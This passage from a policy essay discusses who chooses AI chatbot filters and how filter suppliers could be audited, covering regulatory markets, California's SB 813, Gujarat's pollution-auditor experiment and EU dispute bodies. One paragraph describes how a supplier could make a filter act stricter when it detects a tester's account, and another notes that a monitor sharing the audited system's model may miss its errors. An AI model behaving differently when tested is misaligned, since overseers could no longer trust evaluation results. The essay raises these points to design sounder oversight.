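The compromise also needs rules about what no filter may remove. If the Muslim customer's filter deletes every mention of interest, it could delete the notice that her overdraft charges 18%, which she needs to know. Every filter should also let through the phone number for reporting a stolen card. The list of protected information would be short, and people with very different values could probably agree on most of it.

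### Parents, employers and governments

Parents have long controlled what their young children see, and setting a filter for a six-year-old is another way to do that. But a sixteen-year-old has her own views and secrets, and a filter that hides everything about homosexuality, for example, may hurt her.

Sammy's Law, a bill before the US Congress, would help parents use outside safety software on their children's social media accounts. It is named after Sammy Chapman, who died at 16 after a dealer contacted him through social media and delivered pills containing fentanyl (Knowles, 2026, *Britt pushes bipartisan Sammy’s Law to give parents new online safety tools*). As introduced, the bill would require large social media platforms to open an interface to safety software registered with the Federal Trade Commission. A parent, or a child aged 13 or over, could then let the software manage the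 child's account and receive data from it at least once an hour.

The bill would in effect make Fukuyama's open interface a legal requirement, for the sake of child safety. Supporters say that parents would get warnings about drugs, bullying or eating disorders without unrestricted access to a child's messages, though the supplier would still read them. Sammy's father believes the law would have saved his son. Nobody can know that, but a filter that recognised a drug dealer's message might well have helped. The bill covers services on which children exchange material with other users, so it would probably not cover a chatbot that talks only to the child.

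Another bill, the KIDS Act, does cover chatbots. The House passed it by 267 votes to 117 in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). It would require parental controls, which the chatbot company itself could provide. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that companies would start collecting identity documents or scanning faces to find out who is a minor. A Senate committee later advanced four rival proposals, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Any of these bills that hasn't become law when this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

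Employers also choose filters for their staff. A law firm can reasonably stop its staff from using the office chatbot to write erotic fiction. But filters can also suppress discussion of workers' rights. In 2020 The Intercept reported that Facebook had presented a feature for its office messaging product that would let employers suppress chosen words, with "unionize" as an example. An AI filter could do this far less visibly by making the chatbot give vague answers to any question about organising. US labour law protects employees' right to organise, but employees would have to notice the filtering before they could challenge it. A rule letting staff read the policy of any filter applied to them would put almost no burden on an honest employer.

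Governments are very large customers, so their preferences can affect everyone else. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to write these principles into contracts. A supplier that loses a contract for breaking these terms may also have to pay for removing its system.

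A government has a good case for refusing tools that covertly introduce a supplier's politics into its officials' work. The order does not restrict private customers, and it allows ideological judgements that the user asked for or can readily see, which is close to OpenAI's position. Suppliers can largely comply by disclosing their instructions to the model and their test results. But the order calls diversity, equity and inclusion an ideological "dogma" and names no right-wing dogma. It also treats unconscious bias, which psychologists study and debate, as part of that dogma. A later administration could keep the word "neutrality" and change which ideas count as dogma.

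A supplier that finds it too expensive to train separate models for the US government and for everyone else might train one that suits the government. Separate filters could help, because the government could put its own filter around a general model, as the bank does, and leave other customers with the unfiltered version. This works for what a model says about politics in a particular answer, but less well for slants that run through all its training.

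### Who reads the conversations?

A personal filter has to read what it filters, and a user's filtering rules can also reveal private information. A bank may not know a customer's religion until she asks it to hide interest-bearing loans. DIY-MOD works best when people describe their phobias and traumas in detail. EU law gives special protection to data about religion and health, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection covers data that reveal them only indirectly. It would almost certainly cover a list of subscribers to a church's filter.

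Free filters deserve particular suspicion. In December 2025 the security company Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free browser extension, and several related extensions had been collecting people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots. Together the extensions had more than eight million users. Urban VPN advertised a feature that warned people against sharing personal data with chatbots, but the extension collected their conversations whether or not they turned that feature on.

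Reisman suggests splitting the work between two kinds of company. A few accredited custodians would hold the sensitive data and owe a legal duty to users. Many small suppliers would write the filters and send them to the custodians to run, getting back only the results. Reisman designed this for social media, but it would suit chatbots too. For example, a mosque could write the rules for a filter without seeing a customer's debts. But this would add another layer that a handful of firms would control.

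The chatbot company could run the filter instead. It already has the conversation, so no new party would read it, but the user would have to tell the company her rule and trust it to apply a rival's filter fairly. Running the filter on her own computer or phone would also keep her rule private. The bank would still see the question she typed about mortgages, but not which answers she had chosen to hide.

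## Who would check the suppliers?

The people who installed Urban VPN couldn't see that it was copying their conversations, and a bank buying a filter can't see much more of what the product does. A product that misses 5% of harmful requests looks the same in a sales demonstration as one that misses 15%. The bank may find out which one it bought only after a fraud, so it relies on price, reputation or certification from someone who has tested the product.

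A badge helps only if the tester has a reason to be strict. Suppose a strict tester charges €60,000 and fails one filter in three, while a lenient one charges €10,000 and passes them all. If banks treat the two badges alike, even the supplier of an excellent filter will buy the cheaper one, and the strict tester will have to lower its standards or go out of business.

### Five ways to organise the checking

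A government can write the test itself. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes a Chinese standard for generative AI that requires developers to keep at least 500 test questions their model should refuse and 500 it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second.

Such a rule is clear and limits both over-blocking and under-blocking. But a filter that only just met both limits on the bank's own traffic would wrongly block 49,950 harmless requests a day, five times as many as the filter in the earlier example. The government would need different limits for banks, schools and hospitals, and would have to revise them as attacks changed.

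Hadfield and Clark doubt that legislatures can keep up. They also object to leaving the details to industry standards bodies, because many of the choices are political and the public can't vote these bodies out. The public also can't always read the standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen AI standards from the International Organization for Standardization, under a licence that forbade them to share the documents.

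Their alternative is a regulatory market, which would work like this:

1. The government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve it.
3. Every company in the field must hire a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and can switch.
4. The regulator sets detailed requirements, monitors its clients and penalises violations.
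5. The government checks the results and can suspend or revoke the regulator's licence.

Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, since all of them would have to reach the same result. The government would need to oversee perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a scheme would probably cover.

Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to build technology that directly controls what their clients do, and a filter is an obvious example. But if a regulator made the bank install a filter the regulator had built, it would be both supplier and checker, and the government would be the only outside check.

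*Both eyes open* (2023), a game-theory study of the proposal, warns governments against paying private regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Companies would learn to behave just well enough to avoid being caught, and the regulators would have little reason to improve their methods. The study recommends rewarding regulators unless they miss something they should have found.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) also proposes licensed private bodies, but makes joining one voluntary. A developer that passed a yearly audit would be protected from lawsuits over other people's misuse of its model, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the government revoked a body's licence, all its clients would lose their protection, so a careful developer would have a reason to avoid a lenient body.

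The threat of revoking a certifying body's licence weakens as the body grows. If one body certified nearly every leading developer, revoking its licence would expose the whole industry to lawsuits at once, and a government might not dare to do it. Offering a legal shield in exchange for certification is also a bad fit for filters. A model developer sells a general tool that some people misuse, but a filter supplier sells protection against misuse, so the same shield would cover many of the failures its customers pay it to prevent.

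California began with something close to Ball's plan. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) traces the bill back to a version that would have had the state's Attorney General designate private certifiers. Courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators dropped that presumption and later dropped a planned state commission.

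Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on September 9, 2026. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the rules for designating "independent verification organizations". No company has to hire one. A company that does may pay the market rate, but the payment can't depend on the audit's result. In a lawsuit, the audit will count as evidence but won't settle the case. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

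Voluntary certification needs no law. A supplier pays a private certifier to test its filter against an industry standard or the certifier's own. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that AEF-1, a new standard for evaluating advanced AI, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company they evaluate. A bank that reads such a disclosure still has to guess how much the money influenced the result.

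| Design | Who picks the checker | Who pays | What the checker tests | What happens after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct regulation | The government | Taxpayers, plus the company for its own tests | The government's detailed rules | Fines, or a ban on the product |
| Regulatory market | The company, from a licensed list | The company | Results that the government has set | Penalties for the company; a lax regulator can lose its licence |
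| Certification in exchange for legal protection | The developer, if it joins | Presumably the developer | The private body's safety standard | The developer loses its protection |
| California's SB 813 | The company, if it wants an audit | The company | Risks and controls | No automatic penalty; the state can suspend an auditor for misconduct |
| Voluntary certification | The supplier | The supplier | An industry standard or the certifier's own | No badge, though the supplier can try another certifier |

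In every design except direct regulation, the company under test picks its checker and usually pays the bill.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its dirtier factories to hire private pollution auditors since 1996. An auditor caught cheating could lose its certificate, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But a factory could buy a report for as little as $200, often less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors evidently weren't taking them.

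Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. Half of them, chosen at random, came under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
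- Independent engineers remeasured a random sample of the auditors' readings without warning. Each reading had a 20% chance of a recheck.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. For soot and other fine particles, Duflo and colleagues found that auditors reported 7% of factories over the limit when the true figure was 59%. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the usual differences between factories. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories.

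Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the result doesn't depend on the experiment having attracted more honest people. But the experiment made all four changes together, so nobody can say how much random assignment would have achieved without the rechecks. 3ie, which funds evaluations of this kind, reports that Gujarat adopted random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in its revised scheme of January 2015. India's national audit rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025).

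The same conflict of interest exists in a richer industry, credit rating. A company that issues bonds usually pays the agency that rates them, and before the 2008 financial crisis the agencies gave high ratings to mortgage investments that later collapsed. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Hadfield and Clark emphasize supervision more, since the law shielded the agencies from liability for their errors and no government body formally oversaw them.

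California's ban on payments that depend on the result would have solved little in either case. Even without a bonus, a Gujarat auditor had a reason to write a favourable report, because it wanted the factory to hire it again. A better rule for filters would have suppliers pay into a common fund, which would assign the testers.

Rechecking a filter should be much cheaper than rechecking a factory, because a second tester can run the same product on new messages without a site visit. But rechecks deter leniency only if the penalty is large enough. If leniency brings a tester an extra €30,000 of business and a recheck exposes it one time in five, getting caught must cost the tester more than €150,000 to make leniency unprofitable.

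Suppliers can also cheat without the tester's help. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. A supplier that runs the filter on its own machines could similarly make it stricter for messages from a tester's account, so testers would need to send messages through ordinary customer accounts.

Even a tester with no financial ties to a supplier may miss the same errors as the product it tests. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) therefore grades auditors on who appoints them, who pays them, and whether they use the same AI model as the system they audit. If a tester uses a Qwen model to check the verdicts of a filter built on Qwen, the model may accept some of the filter's mistakes.

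### Europe's market in second opinions

Even a well-tested filter gets some individual cases wrong, and the European Union already has a market for correcting such mistakes by social media platforms. Under its Digital Services Act, people can take a platform's moderation decision to a private dispute body certified by a national regulator. The user chooses the body, and the platform pays most or all of the cost but doesn't have to follow the body's decision. Eder, Russo and colleagues count nine certified bodies in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*.

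Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. The Ireland-based body received more than 24,000 disputes, of which 12,400 were eligible, and took 65 days on average to decide a case.

| Decision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned the platform after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld the platform after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
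| Found for the user because the platform sent no content | 7,378 | 72% |

The body overturned 59% of the decisions it could review. User Rights, a German dispute body, disagreed with the platform in 72.1% of the cases where it did a full legal review, according to Eder and colleagues, some of whom work at User Rights.

People are more likely to appeal when they expect to win, so these figures don't mean that platforms get most decisions wrong. The payment system also creates the opposite incentive from Gujarat's, because the platform pays for each case and a body that often sides with users may attract more of them. Appeals Centre Europe upheld the platform in about two-thirds of the account suspensions it could review, which is some evidence against a simple bias towards users.

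Platforms often don't carry out decisions that go against them. According to User Rights, TikTok ended up handling content as the body recommended in nearly 90% of cases, but Meta's platforms did so in only about 13%. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on complaints from three groups that monitor hate speech, but knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out.

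The bodies' finances also look fragile. Appeals Centre Europe charges platforms €95 a case, according to Heise. That would bring in about €1.2 million a year if every eligible dispute earned a fee, and it has to pay for expert reviewers in many languages. The bodies' association, the ODS Network, still listed a stable financial foundation among its aims in *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (May 2026).

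A similar body for AI filters could take a complaint from the customer whose stolen-card report the bank's chatbot refused. A decision after 65 days would come too late to save her €900, but a series of such complaints could reveal that the filter regularly blocks these reports. Appeals Centre Europe has already found such patterns. When the Slovak group digiQ complained about hate speech, mostly in Slovak, the centre overturned the platforms' decisions in 84% of the cases it reviewed. To do the same for chatbots, the new body would need the blocked message, the filter's decision and the rule behind it, and a bank that withheld them would have to face more than an unenforceable ruling.

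### Rules for filter suppliers

Some improvements would work under any of the five designs. A law could require suppliers to report serious incidents, including failures that harmed nobody only because a person stepped in. If a fraudster's wording got past one bank's filter, a shared report could warn every other supplier. The report should stay confidential until suppliers have had time to respond, because fraudsters could use it too. The same system should cover wrongful blocks, but customers will have to report many of them because a filter's log records a blocked innocent message as a success.

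Suppliers could also be required to publish how often their filters miss harmful prompts and wrongly block harmless ones in each language they advertise. Small tests can make these rates misleading. A filter that misses 10% of harmful prompts has about a one in nine chance of missing two or fewer out of 50, in which case its supplier could truthfully advertise a miss rate of 4% or less. With 500 prompts, the measured rate would usually fall between 7% and 13%. An outside tester should write new prompts each time, since Young found that a good score on public prompts may not carry over to new ones.

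Outsiders cannot check those figures without access to the filters. A law could give qualified testers the right to run a hosted filter at a reasonable price, and cancel contract terms like Palo Alto Networks' ban on publishing comparisons. Suppliers could fairly object to unlimited access, because anyone who can query a filter thousands of times can also search for ways around it. Registering testers would reduce that risk.

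A published error rate soon becomes misleading if the supplier changes the product. Suppliers should give notice of updates, record the filter's version with every verdict and let customers keep the old version for a few weeks. Urgent security fixes would need an exception. The version number alone would be useful, because in Yang's tests it was often the only sign that the model had changed.

Banks also need to be able to switch suppliers. Hadfield and Clark think competition requires low switching costs. For a filter, this means the bank can take its written policy, settings, test cases and logs to another supplier in a standard format. The policy is easy to move because much of it is ordinary text, but two guard models can give different verdicts under the same policy, so the test cases matter more. If the bank keeps 2,000 messages with the verdicts it wants, it can see within a day where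 a new filter's verdicts differ.

Suppliers should not certify their own filters or their rivals'. They must still test their own products, and some of the best testing tools may belong to companies with products to sell, as with Promptfoo, which OpenAI bought. The rule would apply only to the certification that customers rely on. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a public register of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services to audited companies and a waiting period before staff move between auditor and client. Financial auditors already work under similar rules.

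### Cost, capture and barriers to entry

Testing has a fixed cost that is hardest for small suppliers to cover. If certification costs €100,000 a year, a supplier with 200 banks as customers can recover it by charging each of them €500, while one with two customers needs €50,000 from each. Requiring certification to protect banks from bad filters could therefore also reduce the number of good filters available to them.

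A levy on suppliers' revenue would spread the cost more fairly. At 1%, a company with €1 million in sales would pay €10,000 and a free project would pay nothing. The money could fund the random assignment of testers. Large suppliers would complain, correctly, that they were paying to test their rivals. Governments would also have costs. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) put the cost of running an earlier version of the state's auditor register at $5–10 million a year.

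Capture is harder to prevent, because most of the people who understand filters best work for companies that make them. SB 813 requires the state's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies along with safety experts. The engineers will know which tests are realistic and which ones their own products pass. Ball suggests requiring the staff of private bodies to sell their shares in AI companies, and limiting how many of them may come from the industry. If the limit is too strict, a tester may not find anyone able to do the work.

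Governments can also misuse a licensing system. An agency that disliked testers' findings on political neutrality could threaten their licences. Ball would limit the agency to physical harm and property loss, with no general power to make rules. That would protect testers from some political pressure, but the scheme would not cover whether a filter refuses transgender customers more often than others unless lawmakers extended it.

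Oversight can also fail because it is underfunded. Hadfield and Clark cite Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019. The US aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft, and government inspectors had repeatedly reported that the regulator's oversight was inadequate. A regulatory market would need a well-funded public agency, even though one of its attractions is that companies pay for much of the checking.

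If one tester dominated, every supplier would train its filter to pass the same test, and the filters might all miss whatever that test left out. Several testers with different methods would reduce that danger, but suppliers would look for the most lenient one. Assigning testers at random would prevent this, provided the field could support more than two or three.
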